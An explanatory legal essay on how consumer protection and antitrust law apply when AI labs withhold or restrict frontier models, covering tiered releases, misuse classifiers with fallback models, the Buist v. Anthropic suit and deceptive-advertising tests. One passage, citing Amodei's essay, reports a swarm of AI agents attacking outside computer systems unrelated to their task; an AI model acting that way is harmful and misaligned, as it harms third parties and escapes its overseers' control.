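# Consumer protection law and the withholding of frontier AI models from paying customers for safety reasons

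## Forms of withholding and the law that applies

Consumer protection law governs what businesses may claim in advertising, which contract terms bind buyers, and what quality buyers can insist on. It applies to artificial intelligence because the companies that develop AI now sell monthly subscriptions to the public. They advertise those subscriptions by promoting their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons, and sometimes conclude that paying customers should not have full use of a model. Withholding means any resulting decision to delay, restrict, weaken or withdraw the model.

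This section uses an invented subscription, the example plan, to examine when withholding a model breaks consumer law, or costs the company money even if it doesn't. The plan costs $200 a month, and the seller advertises it as giving "access to our most capable models". That wording is close to real advertising. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the phrase "Our most capable model for technical work" on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. A customer might sign up for the example plan and then learn that the seller has a stronger model, which only a few dozen vetted organisations may use. The plan might instead include the strongest model, but with a weaker one answering whenever the customer asks about viruses. Or the seller might provide the strongest model in the first month and remove it in the second.

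### Five forms of withholding

Training produces intermediate and special-purpose versions of a model that a lab never releases to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of that model, mentions a "helpful only" version with no safeguards that Anthropic used to assess risk and did not offer to anyone as a product.

In a restricted release, a lab supplies a model only to selected or vetted users. In a staged release, it supplies the model to wider groups over time as evidence about risk comes in. Mythos Preview was released in both ways in the spring of 2026.

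A lab can also sell a model to everyone and block part of what it can do. The model may refuse some requests, while others get a visible fallback, where a weaker model answers and the lab tells the customer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, works this way for many questions about hacking and biology.

In silent weakening, the lab lowers the quality of a model's answers without telling the customer. Fable 5 is also an example, since Anthropic launched it with some safeguards hidden from users.

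Finally, a lab can restrict or withdraw a model after customers have paid for it. Quartz reported that Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone within days of its launch, after a US government export control directive.

Labs also limit paid plans for reasons other than safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in its subscriptions at no extra cost only until 22 June and planned to charge separately for it from the next day, citing computing capacity. The lawsuit Kahn v. Anthropic likewise concerns how much service a plan includes. A subscriber may be unable to tell whether a limit is due to safety or capacity, and a lab short of computing power has some incentive to describe rationing as a safety decision. The stated reason for withholding is therefore a claim that a court might have to check.

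### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for general use by its own staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review meant to give assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. It was the first time Anthropic had held such a review at that stage. In testing, the model autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available.

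Anthropic's staff had worked for six weeks with a model far more capable than any a subscriber could buy, and the public knew about it from April. Anthropic called the model, Mythos Preview, its "most capable frontier model to date" and reported a large lead over its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic withheld the model because of a discretionary judgement about cyberattacks. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low overall, and it judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release. The basis for the decision matters legally because Anthropic could not have told a disappointed customer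 that its own policy required it to withhold the model.

Anthropic did supply the model to some customers through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. These customers were organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, and the terms limited their use of the model to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, the security firm CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

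Glasswing also charged participants for what Anthropic called a "gated research preview," available through the main cloud providers at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments AI companies use to meter text). Selling access to some customers makes the case harder than one in which a lab withholds a model from everyone. If the seller of the example plan did the same, it would be telling its subscribers that they had access to its most capable models while selling a better one to other customers at a published price.

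On 2 June 2026 the company added about 150 organisations to the programme, from more than 15 countries and sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose partners because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. By then the original partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. The company wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

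One week later it released a model of the same class to the public.

### One model, two products

That release, on 9 June, set the pattern that Anthropic still follows. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model at the same price. Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse and stop the main model from responding. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Mythos, the restricted version, went to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

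By Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. However, some customers lose more than others. At launch, Fable fell back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, because Anthropic chose to release it quickly with safeguards it knew were too broad. Anthropic loosened the biology classifier in August, but *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, its help page on Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, advises against using either for professional biology research or drug development. A novelist on the example plan would hardly notice this restriction, but a toxicologist paying the same $200 might get the weaker model for much of the working day.

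Version 5.1 followed in September and version 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) each describe one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.2 is available on every paid Claude plan. Flagged cybersecurity requests generally go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. On one test of scientific work where Anthropic gives both results, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. For hacking and protein design, Anthropic publishes only the Mythos score.

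The wall around Mythos has also become more porous. Since 6 October, ordinary subscribers have been able to apply for it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, on any paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations with enterprise or API accounts, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
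| Specialized Access | Organisations with enterprise or API accounts, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

An individual must show government-issued photo identification and describe the security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It reviews the top tier with the US government. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

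Since August, enterprise customers have also been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code for flaws. They receive the findings and suggested patches but cannot prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly, and that a product that returns only a patch removes most of that risk. This makes it harder for a consumer lawyer to say whether such a customer has the model, since the customer pays for Mythos's work without using it directly.

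### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI restricted a model in a similar way in September 2026. On 1 September, Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI would soon release GPT-6 Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full power. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. Astra was the first model whose hacking ability reached "Critical", the highest level on the company's own risk scale. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its support programme for defenders.

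In November OpenAI added a separately named version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November for the next generation, again includes a chapter on safeguards and evaluations for "Critical" cyber capability. Both companies now have much the same arrangement, with a public version that blocks the dangerous work and a separately named version for people who do that work professionally.

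Google's clearest case came a year earlier. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it held back Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, while safety testers examined it. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan had to wait until early December. A delay of a few weeks that the seller announces in advance is one of the mildest forms of withholding, and it probably gives subscribers little basis for a legal claim unless the advertising had promised Deep Think from the first day.

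### Three legal routes

A customer or regulator who objects to any of this has three main ways to attack it.

Misleading conduct is a statement, omission or practice likely to give ordinary buyers a false belief that matters to their decision. US lawyers call it deception. Under the reasonable consumer test, US courts ask whether a claim could mislead a significant portion of buyers who act reasonably.

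An unfair practice is conduct that the law forbids because it harms consumers, whether or not it misled anyone. Under the US federal test, the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the European and British tests, the trader must have fallen short of professional diligence in a way that distorts the average consumer's buying decisions. Australia prohibits unconscionable conduct, which is harder to prove than unfairness under any of these tests.

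Contract rights and statutory quality rights require the seller to keep its promises and to meet minimum statutory standards that apply regardless of the contract's terms.

| | Misleading conduct | Unfair practices | Contract and quality rights | Main public enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5; state laws such as California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Section 5 again; California's Unfair Competition Law | State contract law, including the implied covenant of good faith | Federal Trade Commission (FTC); state attorneys general |
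| European Union | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The same directive | Digital Content Directive; Unfair Contract Terms Directive | National consumer authorities |
| United Kingdom | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | The same act | Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Competition and Markets Authority |
| Australia | Australian Consumer Law, section 18 | The same law's ban on unconscionable conduct | The same law's consumer guarantees and unfair-terms rules | Australian Competition and Consumer Commission |

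The implied covenant of good faith is the US contract rule that a party may not use its discretion to deprive the other of the benefit of the bargain. The rule matters here because AI companies reserve so much discretion. Only the FTC enforces section 5, so private cases by American subscribers rest on state statutes and contract law. The EU directives take effect through each member state's national law.

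The most suitable kind of claim depends on how the seller withholds the model. If the seller of the example plan keeps its best model for vetted partners, a claim depends almost entirely on what the seller advertised. If it removes a model in the second month, the contract matters most. Silently weakening a model exposes the seller to the most legal risk, because it can support all three kinds of claim at once.

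### Who counts as a consumer

Many people who pay $200 a month for an AI plan probably use it to earn a living, and much of this law does not protect them when they do.

EU law defines a consumer as a natural person acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. A company can never qualify, even if it is a freelancer's one-person company. The UK definition is slightly broader and covers an individual acting "wholly or mainly" outside their business. Under the Consumer Rights Act, a trader who disputes that someone is a consumer has to prove it. EU law is less settled on mixed use. The preamble to one directive treats the buyer as a consumer if the business purpose is not predominant, while the Digital Content Directive leaves the matter to member states. An accountant who bought the example plan to learn Italian and sometimes pastes in a work email is a consumer in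 the UK and probably in France. A freelance programmer who uses the plan to code for clients all week is not a consumer, even if the seller markets it to individuals.

California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act is worded more narrowly. It protects individuals who buy goods or services for "personal, family, or household purposes", which excludes the freelancer and any firm. They may still be able to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which is open to any person who has lost money or property through the practice. However, a state appeals court held in Linear Technology v. Applied Materials (2007) that a corporate plaintiff could not use that law over contracts that involved neither the general public nor individual consumers. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers under section 5, and a federal court in Illinois accepted that view in 2008. Anyone with a contract can also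 sue for breach.

API customers, who connect their own software to a model and pay by the token, are mostly businesses and mostly outside consumer statutes. Coverage depends on the purpose of the purchase, so a student in Madrid who uses the API for a hobby project is still a consumer. Withholding can also disrupt API customers more than app users. On the Claude apps, a flagged Fable request moves to a weaker model by default. API customers have to set up that fallback themselves, and Anthropic warns that without it, a flagged request stops.

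Australian law protects business buyers much better. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids misleading or deceptive conduct "in trade or commerce" and does not require the victim to be a consumer, so a company can sue over a misleading advertisement as readily as a private subscriber can. The consumer guarantees also protect businesses. They cover any service that costs up to A$100,000, whatever the buyer wants it for, and more expensive services of a kind that people ordinarily acquire for personal or household use. The rules on unfair terms in standard contracts protect businesses with fewer than 100 employees or less than A$10 million in annual turnover. A design studio in Sydney with ten seats on the example plan pays $24,000 a year and is protected by all three. The same studio in San Francisco is not a consumer under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, and would have to rely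 on the Unfair Competition Law or on the contract that the AI company wrote.

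## Whether a lab must offer a model it has built

Suppose a subscriber to the example plan learns that the seller has a better model and will not sell it to them. The argument that the subscriber has no right to it has three premises: a business is generally free not to sell what it makes, a subscription entitles the customer only to what the seller promised, and consumer law governs the offers a business makes, not which products it chooses to sell.

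The argument works for a lab that decides alone and advertises carefully. It can fail if rival labs agree to hold back, as four subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of doing in September 2026.

### Freedom not to sell

American courts have protected a seller's choice of customers for more than a century. In United States v. Colgate (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly may decide whom to deal with. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Court declined to hold even a dominant telephone company liable under antitrust law for giving rivals poor access to its network. The justices worried that forced sharing would discourage firms from building valuable facilities, and that judges would have to set prices and terms. Both worries apply to a frontier model. A judge who ordered a lab to release one would have to decide its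 price, its safeguards and who could buy it.

There are exceptions, but they don't help the subscriber much. Legislatures and courts have required utilities and common carriers to serve everyone, but AI labs don't have that status. Civil rights laws forbid a business to turn people away because of their race or religion, but a lab that chooses partners because their software is important is not doing that. A monopolist can sometimes break the law by cutting off a competitor. In Aspen Skiing (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen lost an antitrust suit after it ended a profitable joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. A rival software company that lost access to a dominant lab's model might build a case on that decision, but a subscriber would struggle to, because subscribers don't compete with the lab.

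EU competition law is somewhat more likely to require a dominant company to supply something indispensable, but there too the requirement usually benefits a business that wants to compete.

Selling the model to a few customers also does not create a duty to sell it to the rest. Anthropic charged the Project Glasswing partners for Mythos Preview, much as a chemical supplier sells a toxic reagent only to licensed laboratories.

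### What a subscription promises

A subscriber is, almost by definition, entitled only to what the seller promised, but it is hard to work out what that was.

"Access to our most capable models" could mean the best models the company offers to the public or the best it has built. The first reading is more natural, because under the second the company would break its promise whenever it began testing a better model, and few buyers can have expected access that early. The first reading becomes harder to defend once the company has announced a stronger model by name and begun selling it to others. Whether the phrase then misleads buyers is a question about advertising.

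European law gives subscribers more grounds for a claim. Under the Digital Content Directive, a digital service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, and the seller's advertising helps determine what those are. The directive also requires the seller to supply the most recent version "available" when the customer signs up, unless the parties agree otherwise. Of the laws considered here, this comes closest to a right to the newest model, but it probably doesn't cover a withheld one. A model that the company has released to nobody is hard to call available. A restricted model is easier to call available, since some customers can buy it, but the seller can argue that it is a separate product and not a newer version of the same one. The seller can also settle the matter by naming the plan's models in the contract.

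### The US unfairness test

A claim of unfairness is the best option for a customer who objects to the withholding itself because, unlike most consumer claims, it need not be based on something the seller said or hid.

Under US federal law, the FTC can find a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Congress added this test to the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n), to limit the agency's discretion. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the main ground for its finding. Suppose the seller of the example plan trains a stronger model and publicly announces that it exists, but doesn't release it to anyone.

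The claim's first difficulty is showing injury. The FTC has usually looked for lost money or a danger to health or safety, though small losses to a great many people can be enough. The plan's subscribers still pay $200 and get what they got last month. They have missed only an improvement that nobody sold them. If that counted as injury, the FTC could also challenge a carmaker for not selling a prototype. A small software firm might argue that it was harmed because a model like Mythos would have found the flaw that hackers later used to break in. But the hackers did that damage, and the firm would have been just as exposed if the lab had never trained the model.

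Subscribers can also avoid most of the harm they might complain of. If no rival offers an equal model, they can't get one elsewhere, but they can stop paying for a plan they find too weak. Being open strengthens the lab's position, because customers can only avoid what they know about. A customer who prepaid for a year would have a better argument than one who pays monthly.

The weighing of benefits is the least predictable part of the test. A lab would point to the attacks its caution prevented, which nobody can count. The FTC could point out that Anthropic released a Mythos-class model one week after writing that no developer, to its knowledge, had safeguards strong enough for general release. Anthropic would reply that it had added safeguards to the public version. A court could find that dispute hard to settle, but if a lab had only refused to offer a model, the court should never have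 to settle it, because the claim would already have failed for lack of an injury.

Other unfairness laws lead to a similar result. A subscriber who has lost no money or property cannot sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. The EU and UK tests require that a practice distort consumers' buying decisions, and withholding a model that was never on offer seems unlikely to do that unless the seller's silence about it was misleading.

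### The FTC's inquiry into denied access

In February 2025, the FTC took up a theory that sounds much closer to the subscriber's complaint. Its *Request for Public Comment Regarding Technology Platform Censorship* sought evidence that technology platforms "deny or degrade" people's access to services because of what they say or whom they associate with. The agency was concerned about opaque procedures, missing notice and the lack of any real appeal. It also asked whether platforms had induced people to join under one set of rules and then changed them. In its announcement, the FTC called censorship by technology platforms "potentially illegal". FKKS's *FTC takes aim at tech platform content moderation* describes this as a warning that the agency might treat moderation that harmed consumers as an unfair or deceptive practice, or as an unfair method of competition.

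The request had little legal force. Gilman (2025) explained in *Antitrust at the Agencies* that such a request is not a law-enforcement investigation. The law firm Wiley noted in *FTC Seeks Comment on Tech Content Moderation Policies* that the answers could still help justify an investigation, and that one question, on whether "countervailing benefits" had justified a platform's decisions, used wording from the unfairness statute. The campaign group Free Press (2025) objected that platforms have a First Amendment right to set their own moderation policies. The comment period closed on 21 May 2025. The FTC had said only that the comments could inform its priorities, and it is unclear whether they have led to any case, rule or report.

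The theory might reach AI labs, because the FTC defined platforms loosely enough to include providers of "other internet services", which would seem to cover a chatbot. It also fits some forms of withholding well. When a classifier passes a virology question to a weaker model, the lab has degraded the service because of what the user wrote. A vetting scheme that looks at an applicant's employer and line of work comes close to sorting people by affiliation. However, the FTC was plainly thinking of political opinions, and it would still have to satisfy every part of the unfairness test. The theory does not cover a model that the lab releases to nobody, because that decision does not depend on what any customer says or believes.

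The FTC asked, among other things, whether platforms had agreed or coordinated with each other on their policies. Doing so would be the greater legal risk for an AI lab.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, governs agreements between competitors. It is separate from consumer protection law, though consumers can sue under it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, all of which require at least two independent parties. A lab that decides on its own to withhold its model therefore cannot violate section 1. Section 2 applies to a company acting alone, but only if it monopolises a market or tries to.

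The present dispute began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI systems were increasingly building their own successors, which made progress drastically faster, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that each lab give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and democratic governments to seek wider agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that some of the coordination between labs would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

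Six days later, four subscribers sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in Buist v. Anthropic, No. 3:26-cv-10693. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that they want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. The suit makes a single claim, under section 1. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, gives the fullest account of the statements that the plaintiffs rely on, most of them public:

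| Date in 2026 | Who | Statement or event alleged |
|---|---|---|
| July | Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Said in a joint statement that "intense competitive pressure" discouraged each of them from slowing down alone; staff from the companies also started meeting in a working group |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Called for "industry-wide coordination" |
| 12 September | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour |
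| 12 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Backed Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would take the plan's first step |
| 12 September | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the essay the right path and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed in July |
| 14 September | Sam Altman | Wrote that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" |
| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief | Confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks |

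Price-fixing cases usually rely on evidence from private meetings and leaked emails. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in this complaint. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts as acceptance, and they call the deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs say this shows that both men knew they were discussing coordination, and that OpenAI went ahead anyway.

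These plaintiffs complain that the price stayed the same while the product became worse than competition would have made it, whereas antitrust plaintiffs normally complain that a price rose. They argue that the companies sell paid plans on access to their most capable models and on steady improvements, so a subscriber who pays the same fee for slower progress pays too much, by an amount they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". This would probably fail as a contract claim, which would need a promise about how fast the models improve. The antitrust claim relies instead on comparing what the plaintiffs got with what they would have got if the companies had kept competing.

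The suit is also weakest on this comparison. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement dates from September, that models take months to develop, and that no effect on products had yet appeared. They say the agreement has already changed what each company invests in and releases. That may be enough to seek an injunction, because section 16 of the Clayton Act covers threatened harm. It is a poor basis for the triple damages they also want, because section 4 requires an injury that has already happened. Since they sued, Anthropic has released version 5.2 of its Fable and Mythos models and OpenAI has published details of GPT-6.2. The plaintiffs can answer that better models would have arrived sooner without the agreement, but they would need to prove how much sooner.

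By 3 October, according to Levine, the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. It is unclear whether the companies answered, asked the judge to dismiss the case or got more time. The first case conference is scheduled for 23 December before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins.

In a related case, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send the dispute to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Unlike those users, the Buist plaintiffs are suing the companies they pay.

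### Safety as a reason for a joint restraint

The Buist plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fears are fake. Under existing case law, they don't have to.

The leading case is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price for a job. The society argued that engineers who had to underbid each other would cut corners, making buildings and bridges dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that risk against the loss of competition. Under the Sherman Act, judges ask whether a restraint helps or harms competition. The Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad", the Court said, so an industry that believes competition is too dangerous has to persuade Congress.

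In FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986), the Court applied the same reasoning to an agreement among dentists not to give patients' X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed, and they lost too. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to keep their next models from subscribers because the models were dangerous, they would be making much the same argument as the dentists and the engineers.

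Antitrust authorities have also pursued agreements to slow technology down that didn't involve prices. In 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The carmakers were holding back a technology that protected people, whereas the labs say they want to slow one that might hurt people. This moral difference is large, but it may not matter under Professional Engineers.

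The labs' best reply is probably that they never agreed to slow anything. The Supreme Court held in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) that plaintiffs cannot get past the first stage of a case by showing that competitors behaved alike and asserting that they conspired. Amodei and Altman committed their companies only to letting evaluators in. Amodei described coordination on pace as something still to arrange, with the government's help, and wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. This defence is particularly strong for SpaceXAI, because the plaintiffs tie the company to the agreement mainly through Musk's post and do not place it in the working group.

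The working group is harder to defend. Its members may have compared tests for dangerous abilities and reports of accidents, as standards bodies in many industries do. But if they discussed release dates or the size of training runs, the defence would probably fail. The public statements don't show which of these they discussed.

Under Professional Engineers, a company may not defend a joint rule by arguing that competition is too dangerous, but it may argue that the rule makes competition work better. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that private safety standards can benefit competition when a body sets them on their merits, through procedures that keep out members' commercial bias. The procedures in that case had failed to do this, because steel producers had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to block a rival plastic product. The labs could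 defend a common test of how well models can hack on the basis that it would help buyers compare products. A joint ceiling on how capable the next model may be would be much harder to defend, because buyers would get less of what they pay for.

Courts also generally protect competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly petition the government, even for a law that would limit competition between them. The companies could therefore ask together for an antitrust exemption, but this protection would not cover conduct that needs the exemption.

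### Waivers, guidance and one lab alone

An antitrust exemption looked unlikely from the start. Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want new regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion. The companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the industry, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and argued that companies could hold safety talks without an exemption.

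Most of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown, and many favoured guidance from the agencies instead. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably stops the agencies from trading competition for safety at all. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

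Several of the Chamber's experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. Such a letter would be useful, but it would not have stopped Buist, because private plaintiffs can sue even if the department does not intend to. Informal government approval has the same weakness. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not an act of Congress, and it does not sound like an order to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

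Other countries have more flexible rules. Australia's competition regulator can authorise an agreement between competitors in advance if the public benefit outweighs the harm, and safety can count as a public benefit. Labs that wanted to delay a release together could apply for this authorisation, but no American agency can grant an equivalent.

In the United States, the safe options for a lab are to obey a law passed by Congress or to act alone, because neither involves conspiring with anyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and described the steps Anthropic had already taken as "voluntary and unilateral".

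Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted much the same arrangement, with a public version and a restricted one. If each company decided on this independently, whether in response to the same danger or after seeing the other's product page, section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. But a subscriber who could not buy the stronger version would have the beginnings of an antitrust case if the companies had agreed on those release terms together.

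## Claims about which models a plan includes

A lab is mostly free to decide by itself to keep its best model from subscribers, but it must truthfully describe what they do get. In a lawsuit over the example plan's slogan, "access to our most capable models", a court would decide what buyers understood the slogan to mean and whether that was true when they paid.

### The elements of misleading conduct

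The standard American test for deception comes from a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. The agency applied it in Cliffdale Associates a year later, and federal courts have followed it since. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller fooled anyone or meant to.

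If reasonable buyers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This puts the seller of the example plan at risk, because buyers could read its slogan as either including or excluding models that aren't on sale. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Professional programmers, who might well pay $200 a month, know that labs test models for some time before releasing them. They are also more likely than most people to have read about Claude Mythos Preview and to wonder whether the plan includes it.

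Materiality should be easy to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and that information about a product's central characteristics is too. If a product with the advertised feature costs more than a comparable product without it, the FTC also accepts that as evidence of materiality, and labs charge more for plans with better models.

Omissions are harder to assess than false statements. The FTC treats a half-truth as deceptive, meaning an accurate statement that creates a false belief because the seller left something out. Silence alone is often lawful, even when the missing information would have helped buyers. A seller that lists three models by name and never mentions an unreleased fourth has probably not misled anyone. If it calls those three "our most capable models", the existence of the fourth might contradict that claim.

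Private plaintiffs in California also rely on a reasonable consumer test, but federal courts there can tolerate more ambiguity than the FTC does. In McGinity v. Procter & Gamble (2023), a shopper complained that the words "Nature Fusion" on a shampoo bottle suggested natural ingredients. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found the front label ambiguous and held that a reasonable shopper would check the back. A court could likewise expect a subscriber unsure what "most capable" means to read the plan's list of models.

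Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law is a general ban on conduct that misleads or is likely to mislead, and honest intentions are no defence. Section 29 bans particular kinds of false or misleading claim, including claims about a service's standard, quality, grade, performance or benefits. A false claim about which models a plan includes could breach both sections, but only the breach of section 29 can lead to a financial penalty.

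Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader breaks the law by giving false information, or by presenting accurate information deceptively, if this is likely to change a decision the average consumer makes about a product. These decisions include whether to keep the product, so the directive also covers a subscriber who is thinking of cancelling. EU law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In CHS Tour Services (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised hotel rooms as exclusive because the hotels had promised it exclusivity by contract, but the hotels broke the promise. The EU's Court of Justice held that a misleading claim of this kind is unfair even if the trader took proper care.

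The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps the average consumer test and adds a stricter rule for advertisements that describe a product and give its price. Omitting material information from such an advertisement is unlawful even if the omission would not change anyone's decision. The rule almost certainly covers a plan page with a price and a subscribe button.

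### Headlines, fine print and boasts

Courts and regulators judge an advertisement by its overall impression. The FTC examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". It warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. In Australia, the internet provider TPG advertised unlimited broadband for A$29.99 a month and stated less prominently that customers also had to rent a phone line from it for another A$30. The High Court ruled in 2013 that the advertisements were misleading. TPG had argued, in effect, that buyers knew such bundles existed and would look for the conditions.

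Fine print works better when it explains an unclear headline than when it contradicts a clear one. A note under the example plan's slogan saying "excludes models available only to vetted organisations" would make clear which meaning the seller intended. The note would not help if the plan left out the best model on general sale, because the slogan would then be false on any reading.

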